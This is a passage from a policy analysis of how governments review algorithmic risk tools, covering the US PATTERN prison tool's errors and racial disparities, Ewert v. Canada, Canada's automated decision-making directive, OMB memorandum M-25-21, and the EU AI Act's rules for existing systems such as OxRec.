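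The developers also made errors in the data they used to calculate the weights. They used each person's age at release, although staff enter age at the time of assessment, and made the same mistake with 11 other items. They counted courses that prisoners joined rather than finished, and treated every day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate work programme. Bureau staff followed most of the published definitions correctly, so they applied the weights to items measured differently from those in the developers' data. OxRec had a similar problem when Dutch officers applied a weight for paid work to volunteers.

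When Hester and Labrecque corrected the data, 37 of the 60 weights changed. They then compared version 1.2 with a provisional version 1.3 for all 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020:

| Formula | People scored | Changed category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | 122,891 | 13,417 | 10.9% |
| Violent, men | 122,891 | 16,227 | 13.2% |
| General, women | 7,778 | 792 | 10.2% |
| Violent, women | 7,778 | 2,080 | 26.7% |

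Because only the higher result counts, many of these changes had no effect on a prisoner's overall category. Judged by the corrected version, the women's violent formula had wrongly put 738 women at medium or high risk, but nearly all of them also scored medium or high on the general formula. Overall, 14,170 people changed category, and 5,478 of them crossed the line between low and medium. Of those 5,478, the old version had rated 2,893 too high and 2,585 too low.

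The National Institute of Justice said the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking part in programmes. But the Bureau also used the score as one factor in choosing whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Hester and Labrecque did not estimate how many of those decisions the errors might have changed.

Still, the review found the errors within a year of the tool's launch, while OxRec's software errors went unnoticed for seven years. No prisoner or prison officer could have worked out from a score sheet that the developers had counted days of work as separate programmes. The law ensured that someone read the code, which was necessary to find this error.

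### From version 1.2 to version 1.3

The report first appeared on 20 January 2021 with a promise that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. A revised text reduced the number to 1,745, the people whose category changed when the Bureau corrected only the published scoring rules. The attorney general had not approved version 1.3, so the Bureau kept the old weights until it adopted the new version in April 2022.

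Hester and Labrecque built version 1.3 with the developers' statistical method and corrected data on people released between 2009 and 2013. They set the category boundaries to keep roughly the same share of people in each category as before. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the result and another problem that had come to light.

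Staff had been scoring prisoners by hand. When the Bureau's research office recalculated the scores by computer, more than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level from the one staff had recorded, about twice the share affected by the developers' errors. Staff had saved only the final category in the computer system, so the researchers had to look for the causes in a sample of paper files. Mistakes were more common in complicated items, such as misconduct reports and programmes.

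The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, which removed the hand-scoring mistakes. A later check found that the software misapplied one definition, counting people assigned to a high-school equivalency course as already enrolled. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) puts 9.7% of the men released in fiscal year 2018 in this group. The mistake changed scores on the men's formulas by only one point, so it probably changed few risk categories.

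### Steady accuracy and a growing gap

Hester and Labrecque tested version 1.3 on groups of people released from prison in successive fiscal years (October to September), using old records to calculate what each person would have scored. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) includes the latest group, released in fiscal year 2019.

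The table gives the range of AUCs for scores from the last assessment before release. An AUC measures how well a formula ranks people by risk. The other columns compare each group's rate of general reoffending with that of white people of the same sex and score. A figure of −5 means the group reoffended 5 percentage points less often, so the score overstated its risk relative to white people.

| Fiscal year of release | AUC across the four formulas | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Native American men |
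|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 0.750–0.784 | −0.5 | −5.8 | −2.1 | +13.7 |
| 2016 | 0.749–0.790 | −2.1 | −7.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 |
| 2017 | 0.770–0.789 | −3.0 | −6.4 | −3.2 | +14.1 |
| 2018 | 0.767–0.780 | −5.0 | −6.9 | −6.0 | +11.4 |
| 2019 | 0.745–0.776 | −6.6 | −7.9 | −4.3 | +12.5 |

The formulas ranked people about equally well. For those released in 2018, the AUC was 0.78 for both general formulas and 0.77 for both violent ones. The faulty version 1.2 had scored between 0.77 and 0.79 in the developers' tests. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the developers had measured some items wrongly, but the AUC clearly did not reveal errors that put more than one prisoner in ten in a different category.

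The AUC also failed to reveal the growing racial disparity. It hardly changed while the gap for Black men grew from half a point, which could have been chance, to more than six points. If Congress had asked only for a measure of accuracy, the department could have reported much the same good result every time.

These averages also understate the gap at the cutoff for medium risk, where it matters most. For women released in 2014 and 2015, that cutoff was a score of 35 on the general formula. About 54% of white women with that score reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women, according to the National Institute of Justice.

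Some errors favored minority prisoners. The men's formula for violent reoffending understated Black men's risk relative to white men's by about four to five points in most years. The general formula greatly understated the risk of Native American men. In the 2019 group, about half of those it rated minimum or low risk reoffended. One possible reason is that some of their criminal records were incomplete, because tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest data to a national law enforcement system until recently.

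The tests also have to treat an arrest as proof of reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, the comparison will be wrong. Hester and Labrecque acknowledged that changes in arrest rates might have influenced the trend, but said such changes could not fully explain the gap for Black women, which already existed in the data used to develop the tool.

The law requires that prisoners be able to change their scores. Among people released in 2018, those whose risk category had fallen in prison reoffended least. But the National Institute of Justice reported that ageing alone, rather than courses or good behaviour, accounted for 31% of the average fall in men's general scores and 46% of the fall in their violent scores.

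### What the department changed

The findings on race led to one change in the tool. In April 2022 the attorney general raised the minimum score for medium risk on the general formulas from 33 to 40 for men and from 35 to 39 for women. This made more people eligible for the extra credit, and a larger share of them came from minority groups.

Among Black men who did not reoffend, the general formula had rated 50% of those released in 2017, under the old threshold, as medium or high risk. For those released in 2018, under the new threshold, the share was 39%. For white men, it fell from 24% to 19%. However, the share of male reoffenders whom the formula rated minimum or low risk rose from 20% to 31%. Some of these changes may come from differences between the men released in each year rather than from the threshold.

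A new threshold does not change how scores relate to the risk of reoffending. A Black man and a white man with 38 points now both counted as low risk, but the Black man was still less likely to reoffend. The department acknowledged this in 2022, and the August 2024 report still used the version 1.3 weights.

Part of the reason is technical. Hester and Labrecque tried adjusting the items that caused the largest differences, but a change that helped one group could make errors worse for another. Separate formulas for each race might be more accurate, but they could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. No tool can satisfy every definition of fairness at once when groups reoffend at different rates.

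The department also moved slowly on the data. In 2022 it consulted eight outside experts and held two meetings with researchers and campaigners, who suggested, among other things, counting convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data. Almost a year later, the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data might be ready. The law requires the department to reduce disparities as far as possible, but the wording quoted in the reports does not specify how large a disparity must be before the department has to adopt a new formula or stop using the old one.

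### Weaknesses of the annual duty

The people reviewing PATTERN work for the department that runs it. The National Institute of Justice and the Bureau of Prisons belong to the Justice Department, the Bureau supplies the data, and the attorney general approves any changes. Yet Hester and Labrecque had not built PATTERN, whereas people who helped develop VioGén carried out most of the studies of that tool. Hester and Labrecque also had access to the code and case data that Eticas lacked in Spain, and the department published results that embarrassed it. Their lack of power over the tool mattered more, because they could report that 14,170 people were in a different category under the corrected formula but could not make the Bureau reassess them.

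The reviews also came late, and PATTERN stayed in use during the delays. The first review postponed the statistical validation until the errors had been fixed, so the first such test, which the law requires, appeared in December 2021, almost two years after the launch. The department promised the next report for late 2022 and published it in March 2023. The "2023" report followed 17 months later, in August 2024.

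Because of the three-year follow-up, even a review published on time would cover people released at least three years earlier. The first four reports measured reoffending only among people who had left prison by the end of September 2019, before the Bureau started using PATTERN in January 2020. The reports therefore show how well the formula would have predicted reoffending. They do not compare the scores that staff actually gave with later reoffending, or show whether earlier release under the Act made people more or less likely to reoffend.

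The fifth report was supposed to cover people released in fiscal year 2020, some of whom would have had a PATTERN score while in prison. The National Institute of Justice warned that the pandemic and that summer's unrest might have changed both releases and arrests and made the results harder to interpret. The three-year follow-up for this group ended in September 2023. It is unclear whether the department published that report, or any other annual review of PATTERN, in 2025 or 2026.

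### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, began raising concerns in 2000 about the tools the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess him, and eventually challenged five of them in court. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised rates psychopathic traits. The other four, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, the Static-99 and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender version, assess the risk of further violent or sexual offences. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

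The Federal Court agreed with Ewert in 2015, but the Federal Court of Appeal overturned the decision because he had not proved that the tools were likely to give false results. In June 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him on the main point. It relied on section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible.

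The majority held that this duty covers the results of risk tools. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but it kept using them without checking whether they were. This broke the law, and Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. Two judges disagreed because they read the section as requiring accurate records, not validated psychological tests. The court rejected Ewert's separate claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

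Under *Ewert*, a prisoner can succeed by showing that the service had good reason to doubt a tool and failed to check it. This eased a problem that had defeated many English subpostmasters, who had to identify faults in a system they could not inspect. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning to judges when a validation study was missing.

The Canadian court declared that the service had broken its duty. To keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might have to stop using them for those prisoners if the differences were large enough. The ruling linked continued use to evidence more directly than the American duty does. But the court set no deadline and did not require regular public reports, so the ruling did not create a series of results like the one for PATTERN.

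The lawsuit was also a slow way to get a tool checked. Eighteen years passed between Ewert's first complaints and the Supreme Court's decision, which established only that the service had to do the research. The case depended on one prisoner's persistence and a doubt that was already well known, so it would not have uncovered an unsuspected coding error like those in PATTERN.

The declaration covered only the five tools Ewert had challenged. It did not require the correctional service to test the Custody Rating Scale, which helps set prisoners' security levels on admission, although the same statutory duty of accuracy presumably applies. In a 2022 audit, Canada's Auditor General found that the service disproportionately placed Indigenous and Black prisoners in higher-security institutions. The audit also found that staff often overrode the scale's result to place Indigenous prisoners at a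 higher level, a practice that a validation study of the scale would not correct.

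## Review duties for government agencies in Canada and the United States

The *Ewert* ruling covered five tools at one Canadian agency. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more general and requires most federal departments to assess an automated system before launching it and review the assessment later. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gives federal agencies similar duties. Neither the directive nor the memorandum binds the courts when they decide cases. In most of the failures described so far, somebody outside the agency had to complain, sue or investigate before anyone examined the tool. A general duty to review is useful mainly if it makes an agency examine a tool that nobody has complained about.

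### Which systems the Canadian directive covers

The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

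The directive defines automated systems broadly, to include any technology that replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision affecting a person's rights, privileges or interests. A simple set of rules can count, and so can a program that only gives an officer a score or a summary. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian equivalent of OxRec or VioGén would therefore be covered, even if its owners called it a support tool.

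Software is exempt if it only performs calculations or applies clear criteria from a law, for example by rejecting applicants under 18 because the regulations set that age. This saves departments from having to assess a great deal of routine software, but it would probably also exempt an accounting system like Horizon.

Another difficulty is that a change in the law can bring software under the Canadian directive without anyone altering it, and the department would have to notice this itself. The Australian jobseeker software applied a fixed rule until Parliament gave officers a choice, and from then on it was replacing their judgement. Under the Canadian definition, a step like this would come within the directive on the day the law changed.

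#### Systems from before April 2020

The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers an older system only after a significant modification, such as an analytical upgrade, an extension to a new group of clients or use in another service. Security patches, ordinary maintenance and a move to different servers do not count. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly affects how the model works.

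The Canadian prison service was using risk tools of the kind Ewert challenged long before 2020, so the directive would apply to them only if the service had significantly changed them. This gap is serious because staff are most likely to take the oldest tools for granted. A department may also have a reason not to improve an old system, since doing so could bring new paperwork.

The immigration department's Chinook tool is a possible example. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), it has condensed visa files into simplified views since 2018 so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers worried that officers were relying on these views instead of reading the full files, and pointed to generically worded refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions.

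That defence would not exempt Chinook, because the scope guide lists summaries that help officers determine eligibility as a covered use. But Chinook was in use about two years before the cut-off date, so the directive would apply only if the department had significantly modified it since then.

### The four impact levels

A department fills in an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it begins designing a system and again just before launch, then publishes the second result on the government's open data portal. The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures to reduce it. The risk questions include ones about the algorithm, the data and the possible effects on people's rights, health and finances.

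The system falls into one of four levels, based on its risk score as a percentage of the maximum 169 points. The requirements in the table come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level of impact | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or none | 0–25% | Not required | May be automatic | Not required |
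| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | Not required |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | By a person | Deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | By a person | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government administration. The department chooses its own reviewers, who may be government scientists, academics or paid contractors. Instead of using reviewers, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Systems at higher impact levels also require more staff training and fuller public notices.

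The expert review takes place before launch, when the expert can examine the design and the test results. No second review is required once the system has handled real cases. The validation of OxRec before its adoption had the same limit.

The scoring can also reduce the safeguards required for a system. Good measures to reduce risk can justify less scrutiny, but the department itself reports how good they are. If its measures earn at least 80% of the available points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 92 of the 169 risk points, or about 54%, which is Level III. With 60 of the 75 points for risk reduction, its score falls to 78.2, or about 46%, which is Level II. The final decision may then be automatic, and the deputy head need not approve the launch.

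A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, the less a department knows about its system, the safer the system may appear. Using the highest score until someone finds the answer would be more cautious, particularly for software from an outside supplier.

### When a department has to look again

Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that it is hard to anticipate all the risks while a system is in development. On paper, the directive requires departments to reconsider a tool without waiting for a complaint.

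Each department decides how often to review its systems. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews if a system handles many cases, affects many people, operates in a fast-changing environment or is at Level III or IV. The 2023 directive sets a two-year interval for reviewing its own text but none for reviewing the systems it covers, so a department that chose a five-year schedule would not obviously be breaking it.

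The 2023 text also requires scheduled monitoring of a system's outcomes and legal compliance. Staff doing this monitoring might have caught the Australian jobseeker fault, but only if they had compared the software with the amended Act rather than the department's own guidance.

Departments must publish information on how well each system meets its objectives. Around the end of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming", more than five years after taking effect. Without agreed measures, one department might report processing times and another error rates, and neither report would necessarily show whether that department's system still worked.

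The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overrides the system, then use these records to find and correct problems. Departments could also use the records to calculate a yearly override rate. Before launching a system, they would have to send the secretariat a summary of how it is fair, effective and in line with the directive.

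The secretariat's October 2025 page on the assessment refers to two reporting requirements, while the 2023 directive had only one. This suggests the government adopted at least part of the proposal. But the summary still goes to the secretariat before launch, so it cannot include results from real use.

A department that misses a review faces little pressure. The secretariat's information office oversees compliance, and the 2023 directive allowed the Treasury Board to impose any appropriate measure under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 proposal dropped that section, although the powers under the Act do not depend on it. The 2023 directive does not suspend a system whose assessment is out of date. Anyone outside government can look up the date of a published assessment, but a system that a department has wrongly classed as exempt may have no entry.

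### Sorting visa applications

Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort temporary resident visa applications from people outside the country into tiers by complexity. The system automatically finds some applicants eligible but cannot refuse anyone. An officer then checks whether there are other grounds for keeping out the applicants it finds eligible, and may reconsider their eligibility if new information emerges.

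It uses a decision tree, a model that sorts each case through a series of tests. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the method and praised its clarity, but recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

The published assessment puts the system at Level II. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts applications and makes favourable decisions. It lists many safeguards, including bias tests, change logs and records of overrides. But as Das and colleagues found, the assessment repeatedly notes that the documents behind these claims are not public, and it gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

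Officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis of an application. This should protect them from the anchoring that worried the Dutch inspectorate, because they have no score to defer to. But it also prevents them from noticing a pattern of mistakes. If the system wrongly treats simple applications from a certain group as complex, neither the officer, who sees only the file, nor the applicant, who sees only a delay, has a reason to complain about the sorting. The department would have to find the error itself.

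#### Whether anyone updated the assessment

Das and colleagues give no history of updates to the assessment. They list quarterly reviews among the requirements for Level II, but the 2023 directive does not set that interval. The National Research Council did endorse retraining the model every three months, which could help the model reflect changes in who applies.

Retraining does not always require a new assessment, because the scope guide exempts retraining that has no significant effect on how a system works. Each of the four rounds in a year might be minor, but after several years the model could sort applications quite differently from the one the council reviewed. The department could check for this by running the same old applications through the original and current models. It could then redo the assessment if the tiers changed by more than a set limit, such as 5%.

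#### What applicants could find out

To compare the official documents with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. They then closely read the roughly 160 posts, about 5% of the collection, in the three groups specifically about temporary resident visas.

Applicants mostly discussed why the department refused people, how long it took and when to apply. One described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for his time in Canada. In its refusal letter, the department called his finances insufficient but didn't state how much would have been enough. Others asked whether an American visa would speed up their application, or compared waits of 270 and 400 days to guess when they would get an answer.

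No one could have answered these questions from the official documents. The National Research Council could see that the model was a decision tree, but applicants could not see which branch their applications had taken. Das and colleagues call this unequal access to the reasoning behind a decision an "epistemic asymmetry".

They describe two other gaps in the assessment. Applicants suspected that their nationality and travel history affected their treatment, but the assessment discussed mainly gender bias. It also hardly counted delays as harm, though applicants suffered from them. For example, one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. The department could reverse a refusal in December, but by then the visit would have lost much of its purpose.

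These posts are weak evidence about the sorting system. People with problems are more likely to post, and Das and colleagues do not claim that the posts represent all applicants. If the published description of the system is right, officers made the refusals. Applicants also could not tell whether a delay came from the sorting, a staff shortage or a security check. The study is stronger evidence of the limits of transparency, since publishing an assessment did not let the people affected check whether the system had treated them correctly.

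### The American memorandum

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. It applies to executive branch agencies, with exceptions for national security systems. Most of these agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as access to government services. This can be true even if a person oversees the decision. The agency must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, train the staff who operate it and arrange for human oversight. It must also seek feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, let affected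 people appeal.

The agency also has to monitor the system after launch. This includes periodic human review to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting where staff use it. The memorandum does not set an interval for these reviews.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. The deadline covered AI already in use, so the memorandum went further than the Canadian directive, which does not apply to most systems from before 2020. An American agency had to examine an old high-impact tool at least once, even if nobody had complained about it. The agency had to stop using a tool that did not meet the requirements, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. A waiver requires a written finding that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.

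The same official's agency also decides whether a tool is high-impact. This can be hard to judge. The Dutch government and some probation officers, for example, described OxRec's influence quite differently. An agency that saw such a score as only a check on the officer's opinion could conclude that it was not a principal basis for the decision and avoid the stricter rules. Canada's rules would apply even if the score only assisted the officer.

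The American rules also cover fewer kinds of technology. They exclude systems that only follow rules people have written, so neither Horizon nor the Australian software that cancelled benefits would have qualified as AI. Canada's directive covers such software if it replaces or assists human judgement.

#### How complete the inventories are

The inventories have grown quickly. Federal agencies listed more than 2,100 uses of AI for 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that the number of listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses at these agencies rose from 32 to 282. Part of the increase may come from better reporting.

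An earlier GAO review, published in December 2023, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in their inventories. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on each use, while the other 15 had left out required details or entered inaccurate data. The duty to keep an inventory had therefore not been enough to produce a reliable one, though the review predates the 2025 memorandum and does not show how well agencies follow the current rules.

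An auditor can find blank fields by comparing an inventory with its instructions, but would need another source, such as purchasing records or a list of installed software, to find a tool that was never listed. Missing entries are especially likely when an update adds AI to a familiar product, because agency staff, like some of the American judges surveyed, may not count it as AI.

An agency may also fail to apply the stricter rules to an unlisted tool, because nobody has considered whether the tool is high-impact. Even for a listed tool, the memorandum does not require the agency to publish its full impact assessment or test results. The public can read far more about PATTERN, because the First Step Act required a published validation of it every year.

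### Relying on suppliers' statements

Public bodies buy much of their AI from private companies, so the official who fills in an assessment may have to ask the supplier for the answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works in American state and local government. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public organisations as members, created a standard form called the AI FactSheet. Suppliers use it to answer 23 open-ended questions about topics such as the system's data, testing and intended use.

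Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. The public bodies wanted information to check risks and decide what to buy. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing, or as an obligation to meet at little risk to themselves. Many answers therefore lacked the detail on design, testing and oversight that buyers need.

Suppliers had understandable reasons to hold back information. The forms could be public, so a frank account of a product's weaknesses might help a competitor or be used against the company in court. Suppliers that wanted to join the coalition first had to complete a form, but the coalition mainly checked for completeness rather than accuracy, so a supplier could meet the requirement with a vague answer to every question.

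The study covers organisations that chose to join an AI governance network, and it does not measure how often suppliers' statements were false. Public bodies outside the network may get even less information. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, as long as buyers follow up with questions, tests or an outside evaluation.

The form may also be out of date for a tool already in use, because the supplier completes it while trying to make a sale and may have changed the product several times by the date of a review. An agency that copies the old answers into a new assessment meets its deadline but learns nothing about the current version. It could instead ask the supplier for a list of changes and run its own test cases on that version.

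Canada's 2023 directive requires the government, when departments use proprietary software, to keep the right to test every released version and to let outsiders audit it if an investigation, inspection or court case requires this. The right matters only if someone starts an audit, and the directive sets no date for one.

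## The European Union's AI Act and systems already in use

The Canadian and American rules bind the agencies that use automated tools. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also puts duties on "providers", who develop a system and supply it or put it into use. It calls the organisations that use a system "deployers". The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include many that help officials police people, judge them or decide on their benefits. The main rules for these systems do not apply yet, and public bodies will have until August 2030 to make most of their existing systems comply.

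### Duties after launch

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data should show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The Act originally required the European Commission to set a compulsory template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

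Article 26 requires a public body that deploys an AI system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the body has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use without undue delay and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. Under this rule, the Dutch probation service might have had to stop using OxRec soon after the inspectorate's warning in July 2025, rather than seven months later.

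The body must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If a tool predicts reoffending within two years, a service that deletes its logs after six months cannot later compare the predictions with whether people reoffended, unless the scores are also in the case files.

Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must update the assessment if it considers that any of these points has changed. The Act sets no date for updates, so the duty depends on someone noticing a change. The Australian officials who thought an amendment to the jobseeker law required no new process would have seen no reason to update an assessment.

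Article 49 requires the provider to register the system in an EU database and the public body to register its use. Entries on law enforcement systems go into a section closed to the public. If OxRec returns to use as a high-risk system, a defence lawyer will probably be able to find it in the Dutch Algorithm Register but not in the EU database.

For almost all the uses discussed here, the provider itself checks whether the system complies with the Act before launch. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

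### Which judicial uses count as high-risk

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A European version of Learned Hand, which researches the law and drafts rulings, would clearly be high-risk. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude purely administrative tasks such as removing names from judgments.

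Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, if they pose no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify if it:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or translating documents.

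Case summaries are harder to classify. A supplier could call a summary preparatory because the judge reads it before deciding. But a summary can shape the ruling, and the exemption does not cover a system that materially influences decisions.

The provider initially decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system, but since the Omnibus it no longer has to summarise that reasoning in the register. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but people outside government who doubt the classification will have less information to judge it by.

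A general chatbot is usually not high-risk under this rule, because its provider did not intend it for courts. However, Article 25 applies a provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. A court that told its judges to use a chatbot for legal research might therefore take on these duties unexpectedly.

### Older systems and the 2026 Omnibus

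The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system and on when it came into use.

| System | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as justice, policing and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
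| Older systems intended for public authorities, with no significant design change | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems, with no significant design change | None | None |

The Omnibus kept the 2030 date but changed which systems count as older. Originally, a public authority had to have its system in use before August 2026 to get the extra time. Now a risk score that a police force launches in November 2027 also qualifies, but one launched a month later must comply from the start.

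The extra time applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a supplier lawfully sold one copy before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model as long as the design stays the same. A public body could therefore buy such a model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

#### What counts as a significant change

A significant change to the design of an older system ends the extra time. Recital 177, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, equates this with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original check of the system and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems because many of them never went through such a check and have no list of planned changes.

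The recital also mentions changes in a system's intended purpose, whereas the binding article mentions only changes in its design. Suppose a service starts using a score for prisoners on suspects, without changing the formula. The recital suggests that the extra time should end, but the service could argue from the article that it continues.

The service repaired OxRec's swapped formulas in 2025, before any of these dates, so the repair does not affect its position under the Act. Retraining the formula on Dutch data, as the inspectorate recommended, would change the weights and probably count as a significant change. If the retrained version came into use before 2 December 2027, the service would still have until August 2030 to comply. If it came into use later, the full duties would apply immediately, which gives the service a reason to leave a poor formula unchanged. The Canadian directive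 creates a similar incentive for systems from before 2020.

Drift does not end the extra time either, because it can make a score wrong without anyone changing the design.

### Is OxRec AI or statistics?

These duties apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy, may adapt after launch, and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The Dutch probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. The service had therefore taken no steps to prepare for the Act.

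The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid rejected this argument because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), pointing out that most machine learning systems in use today also stay fixed after training.

It is harder to settle whether OxRec infers anything. The inspectorate says it does, because OxRec's developers used the Swedish prisoners' known outcomes to calculate how strongly each characteristic was linked to reoffending. The inspectorate regards this as supervised machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples with known answers.

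Bijlsma and colleagues consider two counterarguments. The Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec does not seem to fit this exception, because it combines several risk factors and no rule of thumb would give the same result.

The other argument is that people decided which characteristics OxRec uses and how they fit together, so the computer only calculated the weights. A more complex model, such as a neural network, might learn from the data that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. But naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues suggest that the label depends partly on the profession using it. They also note that classical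 statistics is mainly used to test explanations, while machine learning is mainly used to predict new cases, as OxRec does.

They still think a narrower reading is defensible, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and can change. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

#### The tools for sexual offences

The inspectorate decided that the three tools for sexual offences, including the STATIC-99R, are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. This distinction is hard to defend because the developers of the STATIC-99R also used data to find the factors most closely linked to reoffending, then gave each a fixed number of points. Bijlsma and colleagues think the exception for rules written by people was meant for simpler software, such as a database that finds all customers who bought a certain product.

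A form completed on paper falls outside the Act because it is not machine-based. An officer could add up the form's points by hand or by computer with the same effect on a suspect, but only the computer method could come under the Act.

#### What each reading means for a person's liberty

On the wide reading, a simple formula that estimates reoffending is a high-risk system. By August 2030 the probation service would have to document OxRec, keep logs, assess its effects on rights and organise proper oversight. The service would probably also have the provider's duties, because it built the software around a published formula. Those duties include testing the program, and a proper test would have a good chance of finding the swapped formulas.

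On the narrow reading, none of this applies to OxRec. Data protection law would still require an impact assessment, a duty the service had already neglected.

The narrow reading would also exempt formulas that are not AI from a ban in Article 5, regardless of how officers use the scores. Since February 2025, that article has prohibited AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, with no extra time for older systems. The inspectorate noted that OxRec appears at first sight to match this description. It falls outside the ban because an officer makes the final assessment using other information too. That exception would be hard to defend if officers simply copied the score.

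Bijlsma and colleagues worry that the wide reading would turn the AI Act into a law on statistics, affecting ordinary methods in schools, banks and hospitals. The strict duties apply only to certain uses, which limits the problem, but those uses include credit scoring and recruitment. Bijlsma and colleagues do not resolve the dilemma, and they warn that supervisors in 27 countries may reach different answers.

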